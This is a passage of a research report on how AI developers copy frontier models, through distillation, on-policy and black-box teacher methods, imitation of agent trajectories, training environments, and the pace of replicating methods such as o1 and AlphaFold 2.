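Nathan Lambert of Interconnects expects the starting point to matter less over time. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplied much more of the improvement over the base model, so a good teacher mattered more. He describes SFT today as the start of a long process in which the developer generates and filters more data, then refines the model with extensive reinforcement learning. The increase from Qwen's 170 steps of reinforcement learning in 2025 to Microsoft's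 thousands in 2026 fits this account.

### Do developers distill during reinforcement learning?

In July 2026 the business analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* that reinforcement learning had made distillation more valuable. Reinforcement learning requires environments, meaning tasks and the software and checks that go with them. Thompson writes that Chinese developers don't have to build these from scratch, because they "can simply use frontier labs models as teachers" and improve quickly at much lower cost. He adds that Western developers do something similar. Thinking Machines, for example, relied on Chinese models for the starting point of its own reinforcement learning.

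Lambert replied that Chinese developers do not use Fable or the other strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks that grading with a model is messy and would bring only a modest gain, and that nobody could afford to use Fable for it. Fable 5 also probably came out too late to teach Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 at all.

The point about cost is only partly convincing. Microsoft trains on up to 12,000 attempts at each step. If Fable 5.2 read 20,000 tokens of each attempt and wrote a 1,000-token verdict, each grade would cost 20 cents at list prices, or $2.4 million for every thousand steps. That is a lot for one part of one run, and developers make many experimental runs. But a company like MiniMax, which spent $142 million on R&D compute in nine months, could pay it once if the gain were large. The better argument is that such a company rarely needs to, because programs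 can check most mathematics and code for almost nothing, and cheaper models can grade much of the rest.

Anthropic detected DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against rubrics. If all of the roughly 150,000 exchanges it attributes to DeepSeek had been grades, they would have covered only about 12 training steps at Microsoft's batch size. At R1-Zero's 512 attempts per step, they would have covered about 290 steps, which is more significant because DeepSeek used trained graders for only 400 steps of R1's training. But DeepSeek also used Claude for other things, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that a live training run is extremely unlikely because the requests came through so many separate accounts. He thinks DeepSeek was more likely running a small experiment or getting an internal model started.

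Thompson's argument doesn't depend entirely on grading. A frontier model's traces contain some of what it learned in its own environments, so a student can get part of the benefit through SFT without having those environments. A strong model can also write new tasks. But neither removes what Millidge considers the real bottleneck, building varied environments that a model can't cheat in and checks that give reliable rewards. Lambert likewise finds that good prompts with well-designed environments are often the hardest thing to get.

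### On-policy distillation

There is a form of distillation that really does happen while the student makes its own attempts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher reads it, working out how probable it would have found each token. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes the method in its most common form. Each token gets a score:

score = log (teacher's probability for the token ÷ student's probability for the token)

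After "She poured the coffee into a", the teacher gave "cup" a probability of 0.64 and "shoe" a probability of 0.01, while the student gave both 0.25. If the student writes "cup", the score is +0.9, and if it writes "shoe", the score is −3.2. Training then raises or lowers the probability of that token, as in RLVR.

A teacher's feedback is far more detailed than a single reward. After a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens, GRPO gives every token the same penalty, while a teacher can give its lowest scores to the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. The student can also learn from a problem it never solves, and from a single attempt rather than a group. The teacher only has to score the student's text, which is much faster than generating it.

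The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares the two methods on a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on its teachers' answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teachers' answers | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

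On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning for a tenth of the GPU-hours. The Qwen team also reports that distillation increased the share of AIME problems the student could solve at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. That increase amounts to only one problem in each year's competition. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the teachers, which had been through reinforcement learning.

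A smaller experiment in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. With a variant of on-policy distillation and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 10% to more than 41% on the 2024 AIME in 150 updates. GRPO reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. On-policy distillation isn't always reliable, though. Its ordinary form collapsed midway through training on a set of logic puzzles.

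### Why developers mostly use it on their own models

On-policy distillation in this form needs the teacher's logits, which rules out using a rival's closed model as the teacher. Large developers mainly use the method to combine their own models.

They do this because a skill that a model gains in one stage of reinforcement learning often fades in the next. Training separate specialists avoids this. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a term from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, the specialists all score a single student's attempts. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the other models that use this method. According to Hugging Face, the teachers are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model, so each is better than the student only in its own field. DeepSeek trained each of V4's specialists with SFT and GRPO before merging them.

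The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each. Every prompt goes to just one of them, so scoring with twelve teachers takes no more compute than scoring with one. The chips' memory can't hold all twelve, so the developers keep copies in ordinary computer memory and load each one when needed. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes adding a standard reward for correct answers to the teacher's scores, and the resulting student matched or beat the best specialist in most fields.

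Text may work nearly as well for this purpose. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that SFT on filtered answers can reach the same accuracy if developers tune it carefully, and Microsoft merged its three specialists with plain SFT. Creating the specialists is the expensive part, and each needs its own reinforcement learning. A rival's text can help only with the SFT that comes before that reinforcement learning. This is one reason Lambert thinks multi-teacher distillation makes it harder to trace how much distilled SFT data contributes to the final model.

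### Can a closed teacher score the student's attempts?

Several groups have tried to get the benefits of on-policy distillation from a teacher that returns only text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2-chat to teach the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. For each mathematics problem, the teacher wrote four answers and the student wrote eight. GPT-5.2-chat compared them and wrote a rubric of 4 to 12 weighted criteria, focused on what the student's answers lacked. It then checked each of the student's attempts against the criteria without being told which model had written it. The weighted share of criteria an attempt met became its reward in GRPO.

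The student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 24.2% to 65.0%. The rubrics accounted for little of this gain, since the student reached 62.5% when the teacher gave each attempt only an overall mark. In a separate comparison with an open-weight teacher, the rubric method raised the student's average on four mathematics tests from 15.6% to 45.9%, compared with 32.8% for on-policy distillation from logits and 17.3% for SFT on the teacher's answers.

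Hong and colleagues found a likely reason for the advantage of rubrics over logits. Correct attempts got better rubric scores than incorrect ones about 90% of the time, but the teacher's token probabilities favored the correct attempt only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. A teacher can assign a higher probability to a fluent wrong answer than to a right one written in an unfamiliar style.

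These gains are less impressive than they look. Hong and colleagues trained and tested the student in its "non-thinking" mode, in which it answers without a long reasoning trace. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the same model a score of 73.8% on the 2024 AIME in thinking mode. So the training may mostly have led the student to use in non-thinking mode an ability it already had in thinking mode. Its score on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, rose by less than a point.

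The study also didn't show how much the student would have gained from reinforcement learning with no teacher. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoOPD*, ran that comparison with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the teacher. They also tested their own method. An automatic check finds the student's wrong attempts, and the teacher locates the error and gives a hint. The student then rereads its attempt with the hint, and training puts a heavier penalty on tokens near the error that the student now considers less likely. The method therefore uses the student's own probabilities instead of the teacher's. The table shows average scores for three sizes of Qwen3.

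| Training | Maths: 1.7B | Maths: 4B | Maths: 8B | Code: 1.7B | Code: 4B | Code: 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 16.5% | 16.4% | 34.0% | 44.0% | 48.3% |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 8.0% | 16.5% | 16.6% | 34.0% | 43.9% | 48.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 15.8% | 35.7% | 32.8% | 36.3% | 46.0% | 51.9% |
| Rubrics from the teacher | 22.6% | 38.1% | 45.2% | 34.6% | 45.6% | 49.1% |
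| Hints from the teacher | 25.0% | 40.4% | 46.9% | 37.4% | 47.5% | 53.3% |

In mathematics, reinforcement learning without a teacher achieved almost 90% of the rubric method's gain for the 4-billion-parameter student and a little over half for the other two sizes, so the teacher made a substantial difference for those two. In programming, where tests already give a reliable reward, students did worse with rubrics than with no teacher. Hints helped everywhere, but by less than two points in programming.

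SFT on Gemini's answers achieved almost nothing in either field. This fits Lambert's view that text from a closed model is very hard to train on without the model's reasoning. It also suggests that a follower who can't get reasoning traces may gain more from a teacher's feedback than from its answers.

The feedback is affordable for small models. Zhu and colleagues used 187 million Gemini tokens in the mathematics run for their smallest student, which would cost about $4,400 at Fable 5.2's prices. Followers can also avoid querying the teacher repeatedly by storing its answers once and training a critic, a second model that learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's and supplies the rewards. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) improves this method. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the original version raised the student's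 AIME score by only about three points, so the cheaper approach may give up most of the benefit in mathematics.

Text-only methods refute the strongest form of the claim, that a closed model can contribute nothing once reinforcement learning begins. They do much less to relieve a follower's shortage of chips, because the student still has to write every attempt, eight per problem in Hong and colleagues' case. A teacher can reduce the number of attempts the student needs by making each attempt more informative. The students in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters and worked on short problems, and their teachers were far stronger. A follower whose model is only a few months behind the frontier would learn less from each correction and would need much more compute to generate its attempts.

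## Are agents harder to copy than models that only answer questions?

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by operating software, such as a web browser or a command line. Small models can learn a lot from records of a stronger agent at work. But they catch up less on long tasks, and the best training methods require a working copy of the software the agent operates. The records do not include that software, so a developer copying the agent has to build or borrow it.

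### What the record of an agent contains

Researchers call the record of one attempt at a task a trajectory. At each step it holds an observation (what the agent sees), the reasoning the agent writes, and the action it takes. The result of the action becomes the next observation. Here is an invented trajectory for changing the delivery address on an order in a web shop:

| Step | Observation | Reasoning | Action |
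|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page with a menu | The order should be under "My orders" | Click "My orders" |
| 2 | List of orders | Order 1042 is the third one | Click order 1042 |
| 3 | Page for order 1042 | This page has an "Edit address" button | Click "Edit address" |
| 4 | Address form | I can enter the new address here | Type the address, click "Save" |

Real agents often write more than this. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) studies web agents whose responses have five parts: reasoning about the current page, a numbered plan, the number of the current step, notes for later, and one browser command. Only the command affects the website, but the other parts serve as the agent's memory. A single page can take thousands of tokens, so the program that runs the agent keeps only the latest page and the agent's earlier responses.

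A trajectory does not include the website, so a student cannot learn from it what a different click would have done. It also leaves out the program that checks whether the address really changed, and the many failed attempts the teacher learned from during RLVR. Rejection sampling usually removes the teacher's remaining failures too.

Even collecting trajectories takes some infrastructure. A closed model's API returns only the reasoning and the action, so the follower has to run the website or codebase and send the model each observation.

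### How a student drifts off the recorded path

Suppose a student has trained on many trajectories like the one above, and at step 1 it clicks "My account" instead of "My orders". This opens a page that its training data didn't cover. The page has an address form, which looks like step 4, so the student types in the new address and saves it. This changes the customer's default address but not the order. The teacher never made this mistake, so the training data has no examples of noticing it and going back.

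Long tasks give a student model more chances to go wrong. If it makes a mistake at 2% of steps and never recovers, it finishes a 7-step task 87% of the time but an 80-step task 20% of the time.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift in agents that fix software bugs. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two student models trained on its trajectories 50 times each on ten tasks, and compared the histories the models had built up by each turn. After about turn 10, the students' histories diverged sharply from Claude's, and the gap was still growing after turn 30.

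Lauffer and colleagues then let a 32-billion-parameter student start each task and had Claude take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one case the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before Claude took over, found it and fixed it. They kept the attempts that passed the tests and trained the student only on Claude's part. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems.

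| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full Claude trajectories | 36.0% |
| 2,000 full trajectories and 961 takeovers | 40.0% |

The student solved 20 more problems when takeovers replaced about a third of its training data. But the student has to run in a live environment to produce takeovers, so a follower could not get them from a stock of finished trajectories.

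### Learning to use the web from Gemini

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) tested how much a student model can learn from finished trajectories alone. The teacher was Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, and the main student was the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The study used six websites from WebArena, a benchmark whose sites researchers can run on their own machines and reset after each attempt. Gemini explored the sites, made up 3,000 tasks and attempted them. It then judged its own attempts, using hints it had written about what success should look like. This left 2,322 trajectories judged successful, with 16,353 steps in total, or about seven each.

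After supervised fine-tuning on these trajectories, the student's success rate on separate WebArena tasks rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, compared with 51.2% for Gemini itself. Most of the gain depended on the reasoning in the trajectories.

| Reasoning in the training data | Student's score on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Each passage cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Each passage cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |
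| Complete, but from Gemini with a high thinking budget | 24.4% |

Training on a list of correct clicks helped the student very little. It solved 33.6% of the tasks afterward, only about ten tasks more than before. Training on cut-off reasoning was worse than training on no reasoning, probably because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through.

The last row matters most for a follower that learns from a closed model. Lù and Reddy hypothesize that, with a higher thinking budget, Gemini did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote only a summary in its response. This is plausible because Gemini's own success rate on the training tasks was only a little lower with more thinking, while the student ended up worse than before training.

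The student also improved on four benchmarks that use other websites. The last column shows how much of its original gap with Gemini the student closed.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gemini 3 Pro | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 52% |
| MiniWoB (single clicks and short forms) | 63.2% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 50% |
| WorkArena (simple office tasks) | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 39% |
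| VisualWebArena (tasks involving images) | 28.5% | 33.9% | 49.0% | 26% |
| WorkArena++ (office tasks of up to 50 steps) | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% | 19% |

WorkArena and WorkArena++ both run on ServiceNow, a business platform that was not in the training data. So the student learned general skills, such as filling in forms, but these skills helped much less on long tasks that required combining them.

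More data of the same kind would not have helped much. The first 715 trajectories raised the WebArena score by 6 points, and the last 892 raised it by only 1.3. A newer teacher model gave worse results in a test with an older student model. The student scored 27.0% when trained on trajectories from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.2% with trajectories from Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly better at WebArena itself.

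### Correcting the student in its own style

Ishmam and Marino used a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both to give student models examples and to correct their mistakes. A student first trains on GPT-5.5's successful trajectories, then attempts the training tasks itself. GPT-5.5 reads each failed attempt and finds the earliest step that led to the failure. From that step on, it looks at each page the student saw and rewrites the student's reasoning, plan, notes and action.

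Ishmam and Marino measured the probability the student gave to each token from its teacher, GPT-5.5. The corrected actions were fairly close to what the student might have done anyway, but the reasoning around them was far less likely than the student's own. Ordinary SFT would therefore mostly teach the student to write like GPT-5.5. To avoid this, they had GPT-5.5 imitate samples of the student's writing. They also gave more weight in training to the sentences that made the corrected action more likely, and kept the student's reasoning from moving too far from its earlier style.

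They tested the method on TimeWarp, a benchmark that presents websites in designs from different eras of the internet. GPT-5.5 solved 70.9% of the tasks in the version used for training.

| Training | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| SFT on the teacher's actions | 9.7% | 12.3% | 19.4% |
| SFT on the teacher's full responses | 29.8% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
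| Reinforcement learning | 30.4% | 26.5% | 20.7% |
| Teacher takes over after a mistake | 25.6% | 25.0% | 34.3% |
| Corrections in the student's style | 41.1% | 34.6% | 39.8% |

Corrections written in the student's style worked best for all three models. When GPT-5.5 wrote the corrections in its own style, the smaller Qwen model reached only 33.0%. Takeovers helped only the Gemma model, so the gain Lauffer and colleagues found may depend on the student model or on mixing takeovers with full trajectories.

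The teacher also mattered. The smaller Qwen model reached 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the editor and 26.9% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the editor.

This is good evidence that a closed model can teach an agent through text alone, and teach it better than the results of plain imitation suggest. But GPT-5.5 could see what the student had seen only because the researchers could replay the student's actions on their own copies of the sites. The Qwen students also scored below 8% on a benchmark of live websites with every method, including this one.

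### What imitation and reinforcement learning each miss

A student model trained only by imitation may also become less flexible. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search tool. They used the same 200 problems for SFT on example trajectories and for reinforcement learning. They then gave each model 64 attempts at every test question and counted the questions it answered correctly at least once.

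| Type of question (100 of each) | Original model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

A question of the second type might ask for the nationality of a film's director, so the agent must find the director's name before searching for the nationality. On these questions, reinforcement learning gained five and lost one, while SFT gained three and lost seven. The imitating model also became much more repetitive. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

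Zhai and colleagues' results are too weak to support their conclusion that reinforcement learning gives agents new abilities. If it had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about one time in five. The evidence that reinforcement learning outperforms SFT is stronger. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the SFT agent did not, while the SFT agent solved only one that the other did not. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

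However, Zhai and colleagues built the SFT examples from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs contain the answer, not from a teacher model's output. The examples therefore probably go straight to the right paragraphs, without the false starts of a real agent. Trajectories from a strong model might have done less harm.

Reinforcement learning has the opposite weakness, because it needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. *Compositional Skill Acquisition in Agentic Pipelines via Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Distillation* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compares it with distillation on 100 coding tasks in four categories. Reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on error recovery from 0 to 1.0, the maximum. But the trained model scored 0 wherever the original rarely succeeded, including on tasks that required calling tools and APIs. Distillation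 solved that category and had the best overall result, but it failed in categories where reinforcement learning worked. The paper therefore recommends distillation first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

There are too few tasks for the exact scores to mean much, but the pattern makes sense. A student model can learn to use an unfamiliar tool from a teacher's examples, while error recovery is the skill that appears least in successful trajectories.

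### What the environments cost

Training an agent by reinforcement learning takes a very large number of interactions with its environment. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes runs in which a 9-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step for 80 steps, or 10,240 attempts per run. Each attempt could include up to 80 tool calls, so one small run might need more than 800,000 calls, all executed in working copies of real software.

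The tasks also need reliable checks. In the same study, auditing a task cost at least $1.30 in model use. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) calls the supply of environments a major bottleneck for coding agents and notes that SWE-Gym, one of the first open collections, had 2,438 tasks. Auditing all of them would cost about $3,200, and auditing a million at least $1.3 million. The larger sum is less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in nine months, though it excludes the cost of building and running the environments.

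Followers do build training environments. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a method for producing millions of checkable coding environments. Reinforcement learning in these environments raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a multilingual coding benchmark from about 32% to 42%, and the developers then applied the method to their flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

A follower can also train a coding agent without writing or running any tests, as Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) did in *SERA*. They pointed an open-weight teacher, GLM-4.5-Air or GLM-4.6, at a random function in a codebase and asked for a vaguely described improvement. The teacher wrote a request describing its change, then tried to carry out that request from scratch. The researchers compared the two versions line by line so they could discard trajectories where the versions didn't overlap. With up to 7,400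 examples, students trained on unchecked trajectories did just as well as those trained on checked ones.

This result conflicts with Lù and Reddy's, whose student model scored 4.5 points lower when they left the failed trajectories in. The difference could be because a coding agent that makes a sensible change other than the intended one still demonstrates useful skills, whereas a web agent that fails may be acting aimlessly.

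Shen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter student model that solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 24.4% for the original Qwen model. GLM-4.6 solved 60.8%, so the training closed about two-thirds of the gap between Qwen and GLM-4.6. Generating the data and training the student cost about $2,000 in total. Shen and colleagues estimate that their method matches SkyRL-Agent, a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, at 1/26 of the cost.

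If cost is proportional to compute, that is a 26-fold saving, far more than Epoch AI's "several-fold" guess. But the figure covers only the last stage of training, not the Qwen model's pretraining, and it applies to a performance level well below the teacher's. Shen and colleagues expect students to remain largely limited by their teachers, and say reinforcement learning may be the only way forward at the frontier. Their method still needed running copies of 121 codebases, which an earlier project had already collected.

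Coding agents are relatively easy to copy because so much code is public. A follower can download thousands of open-source projects, but not a bank's internal systems or a hospital's records software. A teacher model might help write imitations of such software, but the follower still has to get them working and run them.

### Long tasks and larger students

Agentic skill is probably the most valuable thing to copy, because models that look similar on simple operations can perform very differently on long tasks. Before training, Lù and Reddy's student model scored 85% as high as Gemini on MiniWoB but only 5% as high on WorkArena++. It makes sense, then, that Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on Claude's agentic skills.

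These experiments provide little evidence of how much such companies could gain. The web students had at most 9 billion parameters and the coding students 32 billion, and nearly all started far behind their teachers. A large model already trained in its own environments would drift less but also have less to learn. The tasks were also short, while commercial agents now work for hours at a time. None of the studies measured how a student's drift grows over hundreds or thousands of steps.

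Most of the researchers also used websites, codebases and tests that others had released for free. Their budgets therefore leave out the cost of building these environments, which is the expense a follower can least avoid when no public environment exists for the skill it wants.

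## How quickly can a follower reproduce a leader's methods?

Followers have reproduced major advances within two to eight months, sometimes from very little public information, but they still had to do a lot of research. A follower can't learn the leader's training methods from its model's outputs. If it knew them, it could skip much of the research, which costs far more than the final training runs.

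### What it costs to find out what works

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it went to final training runs. Epoch AI derived the total from press reports, which gave $3 billion for training and a $1 billion accounting charge for research. The charge was one year's share of a larger sum, which Epoch AI assumed was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

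The cost of the final runs is less certain. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of it, using 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that run could have cost from $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu made the same comparison for MiniMax and Zhipu, using their published accounts.

| Developer | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
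|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5,000m | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141m | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Zhipu | $216m | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The last column covers experiments, synthetic data and models that the developers never released. A follower that could skip all of this would need only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute to build the same models. By these figures, copying methods could reduce compute by at most about tenfold, which is more than the severalfold reduction Epoch AI guesses for distillation.

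MiniMax and Zhipu save much less than that. MiniMax spent the highest share of its total on final runs, but a large part of that went on its Hailuo video models. Without Hailuo the share falls to about 12%, although Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind Hailuo from the total. Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's, but the true figure may be lower because its reported total leaves out chips it owns. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, since they have only three companies and wide margins of error for each.

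These figures are also old for this industry. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The split may also have changed as reinforcement learning has grown.

DeepSeek probably did a lot of its own research too. Press reports said it had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion. These could have supplied the 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's final run in under three days. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that companies use such extra chips to develop the ideas behind their models, and sometimes to train larger models that aren't ready for release. Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls and could not confirm the number of chips, but even a tenth as many could have supplied far more chip-hours in a year than the final run needed.

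### AlphaFold 2: about seven months from a conference talk

The best-documented case of replication comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI company, presented AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, a contest in predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined its approach in a talk but didn't publish the method.

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas they took from the talk. AlphaFold 2 started from the sequences of related proteins rather than from statistics about them, and it used attention, which lets distant parts of a sequence influence each other. It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein, and it adjusted the positions of the atoms directly.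 DeepMind trained all the parts together instead of one at a time.

The talk left out the exact design and most of the training details, so Baek and colleagues tried many ways of connecting the parts. Their first successful network, with one track for the sequence and one for the distances, was considerably better than the next-best method after AlphaFold 2. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which was their own idea, improved accuracy further. They published the result, RoseTTAFold, on July 15, 2021, the same day DeepMind published its AlphaFold 2 paper.

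RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but was less accurate. Epoch AI estimated from a graph that RoseTTAFold's average accuracy was 80.3% and AlphaFold 2's was 90.2%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match, so RoseTTAFold's shortfall was about twice as large.

Some of this gap may come from computing power rather than missing knowledge. Baek and colleagues didn't have enough chip memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used pieces totaling 260 amino acids. DeepMind reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one chip after finding the related sequences.

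This replication was easier than copying a frontier language model for two reasons. The Washington group was already among the best in the world at the problem, having come second at CASP14. The training run was also small enough for a university group to try many designs. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2 and less than a two-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

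### Reasoning models: ten weeks from an announcement

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024, and released an early version called o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the model had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning and its scores rose steadily with more training and more time to think. It included a few sample reasoning traces but left out the training tasks, the rewards and the procedure. OpenAI also hid the full traces from users, partly for "competitive advantage".

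Ten weeks later, DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of R1 and reported that it matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH. Alibaba released QwQ the following week. In *QwQ*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described the model as clearly inspired by OpenAI's work on o1.

Three more models appeared in January 2025, about 19 weeks after the announcement. DeepSeek's finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 74.4% OpenAI had announced for the full o1. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao et al., 2025) reported 77.5% on AIME for Moonshot's model. Google's new version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, according to *Gemini Thinks Faster*, while o1 scored 77.3%.

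Counting from o1's announcement makes the lag look shorter than it was, because OpenAI had probably finished developing the model some time earlier. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach in about two weeks, but there is no public evidence for this.

Amodei gives two reasons why so many companies succeeded at the same time. First, each already had a strong pretrained model. DeepSeek had V3, and turning it into R1 cost only about $294,000 in chip time. Second, reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so a company didn't need a leader's budget to get good results. Amodei expected small budgets to stop being enough soon, as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

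Reinforcement learning runs have grown since R1-Zero, which used about 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines used more than 30 million for its 2026 model Inkling. A follower copying the method today would have to pay for a much longer run to match the leaders' current results.

DeepSeek also had a head start because its researchers had published GRPO in early 2024. This makes it hard to say how much of R1 was replication. OpenAI's announcement may mainly have shown DeepSeek that scaling up this kind of training was worth the money.

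R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 is right. Copying may explain little of that difference. Amodei guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models. If both guesses are right, it would have been normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, even without copying.

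### How methods spread

A follower can learn a leader's methods most directly from papers. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward rules, the number of attempts per question, the learning rate and the length limits, so another developer with a good base model could attempt the same training. Open weights reveal a model's design even without a paper, and a follower can build on them. With a closed model, a follower can only study its behavior for clues to how the developer built it.

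Researchers also spread knowledge when they change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. They may know which ideas failed. Papers rarely report failures, and knowing about them can save a follower a lot of wasted experiments. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French company with less compute. Hiring also helps the leaders, who recruit many people from universities.

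Just knowing that something is possible can help a follower. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Before o1, a developer had to divide its experiments among many plausible directions, but afterwards it could concentrate on one that it knew was likely to work. A leader can't keep this knowledge secret if it wants to sell the product.

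Epoch AI doubts that all these channels together could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. It cites economic research in which a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their R&D by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of progress in AI, so this is only rough evidence that firms gain a limited benefit from each other's R&D.

### Why knowing the method isn't enough

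A published method still leaves a lot for the follower to test. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, used a variant of GRPO to train its coding model Composer 2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts, which can turn a trivial difference into a large penalty. If 15 attempts earn a reward of 1.00 and a sixteenth earns 0.99 because it was slightly too long, the sixteenth gets a score of −3.9. A wrong answer in a group where a quarter of the attempts are right gets only −0.58. Cursor therefore left out the division, as its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains.

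The published advice can also conflict. Some researchers recommend ignoring attempts that exceed the maximum length, while others found that this gave mixed results or made answers grow too quickly. Cursor tried this on a small scale, saw no benefit and decided against it. Cursor also gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, to check that the extra training improved later reinforcement learning results. A follower has to repeat much of this work because a setting that suits one model may not suit another.

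How long replication takes depends on which part of the training the new method changes. R1's three training stages used about 147,000 chip-hours, which would take three days on 2,000 chips. V3's pretraining would take eight weeks on the same chips. A method that improves a finished model can therefore spread very quickly, but to copy one that changes pretraining, a follower must start a long run from scratch. The leaders' own runs may take even longer. GPT-4.5's is estimated at 90 to 165 days.

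Some methods also give a larger efficiency gain to the developer with more compute. Epoch AI's example is the Transformer, whose advantage over earlier designs grows with the size of the training run. If a new method triples the leader's efficiency but raises the follower's by only 50%, a tenfold gap in effective compute grows to twentyfold, even if the follower copies the method perfectly on the first day.

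### American developers also borrow from Chinese ones

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Cursor had compared several base models on their programming knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run, and Kimi K2.5 came out best overall. Cursor then trained it further on a dataset of mostly code and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning.

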